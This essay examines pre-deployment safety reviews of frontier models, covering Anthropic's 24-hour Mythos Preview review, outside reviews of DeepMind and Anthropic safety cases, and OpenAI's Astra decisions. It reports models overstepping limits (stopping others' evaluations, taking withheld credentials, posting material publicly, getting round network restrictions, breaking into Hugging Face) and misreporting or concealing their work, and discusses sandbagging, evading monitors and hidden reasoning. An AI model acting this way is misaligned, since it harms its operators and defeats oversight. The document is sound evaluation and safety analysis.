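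The public knows about the testers' objection only because the launch went wrong, so the case is weak evidence about how often such a delay would be worthwhile. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say in its account whether testers were uneasy about the others. If they were uneasy about every update, their unease contained almost no information about HH. OpenAI may also have held back some updates because of a tester's doubts, and outsiders would probably never hear of those. The company could measure its testers' reliability by recording each one's verdict before every launch and comparing it with what users report afterwards.

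## The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026 Anthropic gave a team of its staff 24 hours to test a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, before employees could widely use it as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The team recommended going ahead, and internal use began on 24 February. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during that use, and the team had missed the most worrying kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published on 7 April, is the main source on the review and includes the company's own criticisms of it.

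### How the review worked

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had let staff use a snapshot of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early snapshots could work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, sometimes with settings that let them act with little human approval. Mythos Preview became so much more capable during training that Anthropic wanted some assurance that a misaligned model would not damage its systems from inside. The company kept the first deployable version out of its agentic tools for 24 hours and restricted it to a small group of testers.

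Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit, in which another AI model invented situations, played the user and looked for misbehaviour;
- an audit of an altered version of the model, in which researchers had suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness;
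- tests of whether the model was capable of getting round safeguards;
- checks for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities;
- measurements of how much the model could work out in a single pass through its network, before writing any reasoning that a person could read;
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents, with automated monitoring of the new model's responses;
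- a look at its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning;
- model red-teaming by security specialists, who tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before Anthropic lifted the block. Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the team could only advise. But unlike the GPT-4o update that OpenAI's testers had doubted, Mythos Preview remained blocked from agentic tools until someone decided to allow its use there.

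The reviewers had about as much access as they could hope for, since they could examine the model's internal workings and training records as well as its answers. Their independence was weak because they were employees, and the leaders they advised ran research that the model was likely to speed up. Anthropic mentions no decision red team or devil's advocate, so apparently nobody had the job of asking which planned uses the tests left out. Anthropic also doesn't say what result would have made it hold the model for longer.

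### What the team found

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals, meaning consistent aims of its own that conflict with what its developer wants. The security specialists could not get the model to help steal its weights or the keys, even under pressure. In one case, the model reported a malicious instruction to the user instead of obeying it.

Three findings were less reassuring. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. It could also do much more reasoning in a single pass, which made it more plausible that it could plan something without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. And it sometimes misrepresented its work, by claiming steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team thought the model's competence made such behavior harder, but still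 possible, to spot in a transcript.

Two of these findings were about how far the team could trust its own tests. If a model is better at hiding things, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it was for the previous model. The team still recommended deployment, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it weighed these findings against the reassuring ones.

### What the team missed

In most of the incidents in internal use, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it on a public website, which the employee had not wanted. Early versions also obtained passwords and other credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. In rare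 cases they took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them.

Anthropic thinks these were attempts to complete the user's task by unacceptable means, with no hidden goal. If so, the team's main conclusion was correct. But the review was supposed to give assurance against damage to internal infrastructure, and shutting down other people's evaluations is such damage, even if limited. Anthropic concedes that when it first deployed the early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed. It thinks the risk turned out to be manageable, but calls the surprise a concerning precedent.

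In about 0.2 per cent of training episodes, an automated reviewer flagged the model for gaining more access to its computer environment than it should have had. In about 0.05 per cent, the model tried to get round restrictions on its network access. Anthropic says its monitoring of training had raised some concern, but that it was unclear how the behaviour would carry over to real use. The percentages come from a review that covered much of the training process, so they may not match what the team could see in February. Still, the company had seen the model take forbidden shortcuts in training, and part of the failure seems to have been not knowing whether to expect the same on its own systems. A premortem might have prompted the team to take those shortcuts more seriously.

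### Anthropic's reasons for the miss

In a later retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the review had not stress-tested the model enough on long tasks, where it works for many steps on a real computer. It gave three reasons.

The auditing model cannot easily simulate a very long session with realistic files, error messages and interruptions. Many of the worst behaviours are also rare, so testers need many sessions to see even one instance.

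The review also faced a conflict between safety and variety. Blocking access protects the company by keeping most people away from the model, but those people would have given it the most varied work. The replayed requests were the closest substitute, but they came from a week when staff were using older models. Staff later trusted Mythos Preview with broader access and checked on it less often. The replay could test how the new model handled old work, but probably not what would happen once people gave it harder work.

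The last reason is that a 24-hour limit encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures, as Karau and Kelly's experiments on time pressure would predict. With only one day available, it was sensible to consider the theft of weights first, because Anthropic could recover from the loss of some evaluations but could not get stolen weights back. However, it would be a mistake to treat a good result on theft as reassurance about everything else.

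Anthropic plans two main changes. It will rehearse the tests and the red-teaming on an even earlier snapshot, so the team doesn't lose part of its 24 hours to broken software. It will also run more tests inside the real tools its agents use, which should make long sessions more realistic. Neither change resolves the conflict between restricting access and seeing varied use. Anthropic still thinks the review was worth doing and said it would repeat it for future models.

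### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

If a rare failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, and the testers do *n* independent runs, the chance that they see it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that the failure occurs in none of them.

An illustrative value for *p* is 0.01 per cent, or one run in 10,000. For comparison, when Anthropic monitored internal use, it found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses by the model) and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002 per cent. The rates per session could be higher, because a long session contains many completions.

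| Number of runs | Failure in 0.2% of runs | Failure in 0.01% of runs | Failure in 0.0002% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 2% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 6% |

A team that does 1,000 runs will therefore usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. It would need about 30,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing that failure, and about 1.5 million to be as sure of seeing the rarest failure in the table. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs the 24-hour review included.

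A reviewer can also use the formula backwards. If *n* runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 5,000 runs, that limit is 0.06 per cent. "No failures in 5,000 runs" is much more useful in a recommendation than "no evidence of failures", because the person deciding can work out the limit and compare it with the number of times staff will use the model.

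The formula overstates the chance of detection for two reasons. First, it assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the monitoring catches only half of them, the chance of detection after 30,000 runs at *p* = 0.01 per cent falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Second, it assumes that the runs are independent. A thousand copies of one scenario with small changes in wording may all succeed or fail together, in which case they provide far less evidence than a thousand independent runs.

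More runs don't help if the tests omit the setting in which the failure occurs. If a model misbehaves only after hours of work on a live network, its failure rate in ten-minute tests is zero, and the team won't detect the problem however many tests it runs. More computing power can increase *n* within 24 hours, but building a realistic test takes people's time, and most of that work has to happen before the 24 hours begin.

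The same arithmetic explains why ordinary use revealed what the review had not, since wide access gives a failure more chances to occur. If each employee starts 50 sessions a day and the failure rate is 0.01 per cent per session, a trial with 20 people produces 1,000 sessions a day. The company then has a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing the failure on the first day and a 63 per cent chance within ten days. With 500 people, the chance on the first day is 92 per cent.

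That is acceptable when the company can survive the first failure. The automated monitoring behind these figures examined transcripts after the event, so Anthropic could use it to discover that the model had posted something in public but not to prevent the post. As a compromise, a company could give a few dozen people access for a week, with limited permissions for the model, before opening it to everyone. The Institute for Security and Technology draws a similar conclusion from the case, arguing that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, but that testing before deployment is still necessary.

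### The full assessment of the same model

Anthropic also carried out a full alignment assessment, which it published six weeks after internal use began.

| | 24-hour review | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before wide internal use as an agent | Throughout the later stages of training, until publication |
| Expert time | 24 hours; number of people not given | Many hundreds of hours |
| Transcripts | Number not given | Tens or hundreds of thousands from targeted tests; experts read hundreds or thousands |
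| Versions tested | The first deployable snapshot | The final model and several earlier versions |
| Evidence from real use | Replay of a week of old requests | Monitored internal use and small trials with outside partners |
| Outside testers | None mentioned | Andon Labs and other partners |

The two exercises shared many methods, including the automated audit, the suppression of evaluation awareness and the checks for sandbagging. The longer one also left time for testing by outsiders. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, found that an early version competed much more aggressively than earlier Claude models when instructed to maximise profit. Another partner gave an early version a piece of AI research that previous steps had already begun to sabotage. The model was more than twice as likely as its predecessor to continue the sabotage.

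The additional time also revealed Anthropic's own mistakes. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the danger of the model acting against the company's interests, describes errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. One technical fault had let the training process take account of the model's private reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and reviewers would then learn less from reading it. Anthropic says that it discovered some of its oversights late in the evaluation process, and that they had put it at risk of trusting such reasoning too much.

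But the extra hours of testing did not reveal the most worrying behaviours. According to Anthropic, these emerged through monitored internal use, and the full assessment covers them because it was still under way at the time. Like the 24-hour review, the automated audits that Anthropic ran during training could not imitate long sessions on networked computers well enough to show how serious the problem was. Anthropic has since let its auditing model use real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's own code and records of real sessions, but the company still finds this kind of behaviour hard to test outside real use.

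Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model pursues the same bad aim across most situations, so almost any broad set of tests gives it chances to show its misalignment. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves badly only in narrow circumstances, which the tests may never reproduce. Anthropic therefore relies on audits mainly for the first kind and on monitored use for the second.

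A clean result from a short review should affect these two worries differently, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is coherently misaligned, that the reviewers would notice this 80 per cent of the time, and that they would raise a false alarm about a sound model 5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is reckless in long tasks, and that the reviewers would notice this only 10 per cent of the time, with the same rate of false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance of recklessness only from 20 per cent to about 19 per cent. Combining both results into one "go" recommendation hides this difference, so a separate conclusion for each danger would serve research leaders better.

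Anthropic is fairly confident that the full assessment would have detected coherent misalignment, according to an article by Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. The article also argues that such assessments aren't yet critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the tests find. If that is right, the 24-hour review protected the company against a small risk, and its main value was as practice for later models. The lack of rehearsal would then matter more than any single finding.

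Monitored use avoids the problem of evaluation awareness because the work is real, but Anthropic notes that ordinary work may be less varied and less hostile than deliberate tests. The security specialists tried to provoke the model into theft, which employees rarely do, so even a company with excellent monitoring would want specialists to attack the model first.

### The date of the decision

Internal use began on the day that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, took effect. The new version required regular Risk Reports covering any internally deployed model that posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Once Anthropic determined that it had such a model, it had 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changed its assessment of risk. It did so on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

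*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critical post with replies from readers, examines whether this broke the policy. The post's author finds the 30-day rule too ambiguous to tell. The period starts when Anthropic "determines" that a model qualifies, and the policy set no deadline for that decision. Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned action to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it is unclear whether that increase counts as significant.

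The author thinks a second complaint is stronger. The policy also required a discussion when Anthropic publicly deployed a much more capable model, and several partner companies had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement. One reader answers that "public deployment" naturally means the public can get access, and the public had no access to this model. Another has lost patience with narrow readings of promises that Anthropic itself worded ambiguously. The author doubts that the details matter much for catastrophic risk, except as evidence of whether the company can follow its own checklist.

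Anthropic doesn't reply in that discussion. Its system card gives the date internal use began, with no comment on the coincidence. The dates alone don't show that the company hurried the review or arranged the timing to avoid a duty to report. A company that wanted to keep a model out of a report could have waited another day.

The criticism identifies a fault that Anthropic could correct. Its policy, as the post quotes it, didn't require the company to decide, before staff started using a model, whether the model posed significant additional risks. The 24-hour review would have been the natural time to decide, because the specialists were already together and the block was in place. The post recommends making the decision before internal deployment.

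### Later Claude models

Anthropic promised in April to repeat the review, but there is no section devoted to one in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, or in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July. This doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the review, which could have become routine or moved into another part of the process. But readers can't easily tell whether the window was longer the second time, or whether the rehearsals helped. OpenAI describes a comparable check before internal use of its Astra models.

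Both cards report what happened once staff were using the models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 got round restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. In at least one case, several agents sharing computing resources acted aggressively against one another while each tried to finish its own mathematics problems. Tests of one agent at a time could not have shown this, whatever the value of *n*. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to get into services improperly, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. Reckless shortcuts therefore persisted at a low rate through two more releases, and Anthropic now expects to find them when it monitors internal use.

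Incidents in 2026 also showed that testing can itself do damage. In four cases, Claude models in cybersecurity tests had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A random sample of 30,000 flagged transcripts would have had only about a 1.3 per cent chance of including any of the four.

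In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. A block like the one in February would not have prevented any of these incidents, because it restricted staff use of a model but allowed testing to continue.

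## Outside review of written safety arguments at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Reviewers had 24 hours to both gather and judge the evidence in Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview. If a developer writes its safety case in advance, reviewers can spend all their time on criticism, and some of them can come from outside the company. The outside reviews described here took much longer. One team spent three months on an argument by Google DeepMind, and METR spent three to ten weeks on each of three Anthropic reports. All four reviews covered models already in use, so none could have stopped a release.

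### How reviewers take a safety case apart

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical engineering, gives reviewers an order of work. It treats a safety case as a tree. At the top is a claim, such as "this model cannot cause severe harm in this setting". An argument connects it to narrower claims below, and further arguments connect the lowest claims to evidence such as test results. The case succeeds only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A review goes roughly as follows:

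1. The reviewers establish which decision the case supports, which version of the system it covers, where people will use it, and what the key words mean.
2. They split the text into claims, arguments and evidence. A test score attached directly to a claim is a gap, because somebody has to argue that a dangerous model would have scored differently.
3. They go through every element and list its defeaters. Some defeaters rebut a claim by showing that it is false. Others undercut it by showing that the evidence would look much the same either way.
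4. They work out their own pathways to harm, ideally before they read the developer's, and compare the two lists.
5. They weigh each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
6. They write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that the system will cause harm.
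7. They check whether the developer has answered every defeater or has explained why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The review of DeepMind's argument

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) applied this method to an argument that DeepMind had published in May 2025. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They worked from public documents, without access to the model, and tried to show that the system was unsafe, as a decision red team would. Bloomfield co-wrote the paper, so the team was not neutral about the method. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the paper contains no reply from the company.

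DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (the ability to act covertly as well as the most skilled people) and basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is in). The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows without DeepMind having to prove that the model's aims are good. Barrett and colleagues praise the argument as unusually explicit for a public justification for deploying a model.

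The reviewers had difficulty at the first step because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". They defined it themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" was also vague, since it could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The wording of the claim varied too. The abstract described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while the diagram of the argument used the stronger "could not".

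The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind only meant to sketch what such an argument might look like.

Their appendix lists 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them, including possible sandbagging, and had said its argument should still hold in the near future. But DeepMind had not quantified the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. Much of the reviewers' contribution was therefore to insist that DeepMind answer doubts it had raised itself.

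Other doubts were about how much evidence the tests provided. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues count the eleven as about three distinct tests. Suppose a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would then multiply the odds that the model lacks awareness by 2¹¹, or about 2,000, while three would multiply them by only 8.

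Those numbers are invented. The reviewers gave none because they thought any estimates would be too subjective. Instead, they described the support as moderate for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tests of both abilities, and weak for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support, and two others counted slightly against it. The two people who weighed the evidence said that doing so had forced them to think carefully, but that the results were not directly useful.

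The tests also examined mainly the language model on its own. The reviewers' diagram of a realistic internal deployment had eleven components, including tools, memory, monitors and the people who approve actions. With these around it, a model could do more, or learn more about its situation, than it did in the tests.

### The premise about stealth

Barrett and colleagues needed no privileged access to find a gap in DeepMind's argument that a misaligned model would need top human-level stealth to do severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model overseen just as closely would have to be as stealthy as those employees. In the diagram, DeepMind worded the first step as "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and gave "threat modelling and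 examples" as the evidence. Barrett and colleagues looked for this evidence and found only a short paragraph asserting the point.

The reviewers then looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a harmful change went through a privileged channel without anyone needing to hide it, and the normal controls failed to stop it.

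The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, because its losses fall well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike example meets the threshold and is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind worded it.

DeepMind could reply that both cases were accidents, and that a saboteur, unlike an honest employee who makes a mistake, has an intention to conceal. Companies also ship so many changes that one disastrous update doesn't show that somebody could produce another on purpose. This reply somewhat weakens the claim that a model could sabotage a company repeatedly without stealth. But if one accepted change can do severe harm, a saboteur needs to seem merely careless only once. The stealth required is then probably well below that of the most skilled humans, though neither side has established how far below.

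The reviewers suggest that DeepMind either lower the threshold or show that its oversight of AI is stronger than the analogy assumes. With a lower threshold, test results that were once reassuring might no longer be, because a model that falls short of the best humans may still be stealthy enough to get one bad change accepted. If DeepMind dropped the stealth requirement altogether, the whole case would depend on the model's lack of situational awareness, for which DeepMind had about three distinct tests. Even a lack of situational awareness might not be enough, since people may supply the missing knowledge in the model's instructions and documents.

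### Counter-cases and the objection from safety engineering

Barrett and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases. In one, they argue that tests of behaviour alone cannot support a claim this strong. In safety-critical industries, developers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the formula used earlier for rare failures, a tester would need about three billion independent runs without a failure to support such a figure. A second is about human oversight. AI systems can produce more work than people can realistically check, and reviewers get tired, come to trust the system or run short of time.

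The third counter-case is about the company. A good test result for one version is weak evidence about the next unless the developer controls changes to the model and protects its testing software from tampering. The reviewers also want evidence that staff are trained and that someone who can resist commercial pressure has a veto. DeepMind's argument left out these questions about stop authority.

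Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards early and change the design to reduce them. Writers on AI safety cases have concentrated on deployment, when a developer tests a finished model and argues that nothing bad turned up. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, with testing as only one step. They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

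Their criticism also affects the justification for using safety cases at all. Advocates, including Buhl and colleagues, point to the method's long use in other industries. That record does not support safety cases in AI if developers borrow the name but leave out the methods.

An AI developer could answer that it can't design a model the way engineers design an engine. It learns what the model does only after training it, so its safety case has to rely more on tests. That is a good reason to expect AI safety cases to look different, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the parts that don't depend on a model's inner workings. A developer can keep a log of hazards, record why it changed the training, and decide in advance what would make its safety case out of date. Reviewers can ask for these records in a few minutes, but a developer that hasn't kept them can't honestly produce them just before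 a launch.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's case had important gaps, which they attribute to the state of the field more than to the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had far more contact with the developer. It has reviewed three arguments by Anthropic. The company calls them risk reports, but they make and defend claims much as a safety case does. Two are about sabotage, meaning a model's own misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. The third review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examines the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models are very unlikely to cause a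 catastrophe by automating research and development.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | Opus 4.6, sabotage | Opus 4.6, automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 August to 26 October 2025 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 |
| Private material | Full report, internal review, sample test data, completed checklist, one staff interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results |
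| METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion | Agreed that risk was very low | Agreed that risk was very low but not negligible | Agreed that risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| Serious objections after Anthropic's revisions | Three, down from six in an earlier version | Two fewer than in the first review | One fewer than in the first review |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could check for confidential information | Could veto the review | Could veto the review |

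METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection would be likely to change the report's main conclusion. It graded no objection as critical in any of the three reviews.

The clearest benefit came from a checklist of the assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm each one, including that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its private reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated again, found that its answer might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. (Anthropic found a related fault in the training of Claude Mythos Preview the following year.) To check the company's answers, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview one and noticed no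 substantial inconsistencies.

In 2025 METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do significant misaligned reasoning by something like instinct, without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR still thought it unlikely. In 2026 the main disagreement was about whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because Opus 4.6 might recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests. METR had raised the same worry about Opus 4. It was unsure about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment, because it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and suspected there was more. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, but METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

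Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than the report suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability itself, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the report's other experiments.

### A survey of 16 employees

In the third review, an outsider checked a single weak piece of evidence. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do AI research had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could.

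Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five individually, and afterwards counted none of them as believing the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it pointed out that following up on only the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) said Anthropic had miscounted this missing response as a negative one.

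The survey's wording was a larger problem because the lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50 per cent". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 per cent, the survey would have shown a unanimous "unlikely", and Anthropic could have read it as strong evidence of safety. METR was also sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own trials of AI tools.

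In its argument, Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research. METR raised an objection that no survey could answer: progress could speed up dangerously before that point, for example if AI systems did all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

### Agreement that depended on the release

METR found the report's evidence inadequate in this third review but still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because it had its own test results and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. Based only on the original report's evidence, METR "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. It would then have asked for much more information and, without good enough answers, might have graded some of its objections as critical. METR also said in the sabotage review that it would have been less confident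 if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident.

Nobody has that kind of evidence when deciding whether to release a model for the first time. METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's reports would have justified a release. A reviewer who put the burden of proof on the developer and had only the written evidence would have had reason to recommend a hold on Opus 4.6, at least until Anthropic supplied more evidence.

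A few weeks without signs of trouble are also better evidence about some dangers than about others. Millions of users would probably notice if a model could do a researcher's whole job, but they would be much less likely to notice sabotage meant to contribute to a catastrophe later.

### Redactions, vetoes and internal critics

Anthropic redacted some passages from the public versions of its sabotage reports, but let METR read those passages and asked it to comment on the redactions. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance. Of the five in the Opus 4.6 report, METR would have described one differently and thought Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside. METR's review gives the public some assurance that the redacted passages contain nothing decisive. But METR dropped or downgraded several objections because of private answers that never appeared in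 the report, and in those cases outsiders have to take METR's word.

The veto is harder to defend, because a company that can suppress a harsh review has some influence over a reviewer who hopes to be invited back, even if it never uses that power. In both 2026 reviews Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none appeared. Anthropic didn't use the veto. The only change METR reports from the publication checks was a rewording of one minor objection about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

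Anthropic's own staff also review the reports critically. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger alongside METR's. The company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does the internal reviews, and Anthropic (2025) made the redacted passages available to that team and to technical employees more widely. Internal critics know the systems better than METR can, but the company they criticise pays them. METR read the team's review during each of its own reviews, which saved time and probably pointed it to problems it would have missed. The two sets of objections are therefore not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence.

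The 2025 exercise was a pilot, and Anthropic noted that its policy did not yet depend on the report's conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

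### What would fit into two days

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a much faster review is possible. Six people working for two days would have 12 person-days, compared with roughly 78 in their own project. But their experience suggests that the first few days are far more productive than the rest. Each member began by reading the case alone and writing down doubts. The combined lists already contained many of the problems that the team spent the following weeks developing, and it was clear by then that the case was incomplete. Readers with more experience of AI and safety work found more problems immediately. The team says that, with closer contact, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further.

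The table gives a rough judgement of what is feasible, based on how these four reviews went.

| Step | Feasible in two days? | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim and scope | Yes, in a few hours | A named snapshot and a written description of its use |
| Split the case into claims, arguments and evidence | Yes, if the developer supplies it in that form | A structured safety case |
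| List defeaters | Yes, for the most serious | The developer's own list, with its answers |
| Build harm pathways | Only a comparison with the developer's | The reviewers' own list, from work on an earlier model |
| Weigh the evidence | Only for the tests that matter most | Raw results, and thresholds set before testing |
| Write counter-cases | One, against the weakest important premise | Nothing |
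| Question the developer | One round | Staff free to answer |
| Repeat tests or audit the company's procedures | No | Earlier tests and audits by outsiders |

The reviewers would read alone on the first morning, so that they don't all adopt the first worry someone raises, and pool their doubts at midday. In the afternoon, pairs would each take one branch of the argument and then criticise each other's work, as two of Barrett's team did. They would send their questions to the developer that evening. They would spend the second day on the developer's answers, one counter-case and a written verdict. The objection to the stealth premise would fit this schedule, because it needed only the published argument and some well-known accidents.

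The correction about private reasoning probably wouldn't fit into a rushed review, since Anthropic had to go back and investigate its own training. A developer could complete METR's checklist weeks earlier and update it for the final snapshot. Reviewers would then check answers that somebody had already investigated, and they would see on the first morning which questions the developer couldn't answer.

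A short review can reject a safety case much more easily than it can approve one, because one sound objection is enough to reject it, while approval requires answering every objection. This suits a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer. But reviewers found serious faults in all four of the arguments described here. If every case fails, the decision-maker can't learn anything about a particular model from its failure, and managers will learn to ignore the reviewers.

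METR's grades could help avoid this problem. The company could agree in advance that minor and significant objections go to the decision-maker with the developer's answers, and that an unanswered critical objection means a hold. Reviewers would have to grade each objection using only the evidence available before release. Under these rules, the report on automated research might have led Anthropic to hold Opus 4.6 until it had better evidence than a survey of 16 people.

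## OpenAI's decisions to delay, release and shelve Astra models

METR reviewed Anthropic's models after their release, too late for any objection to delay them. OpenAI faced doubts about its Astra models before release. In August 2026 it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. In September it released that model, then shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

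### An accident during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), later tests suggest that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the attack, which implies that the agents were working without them.

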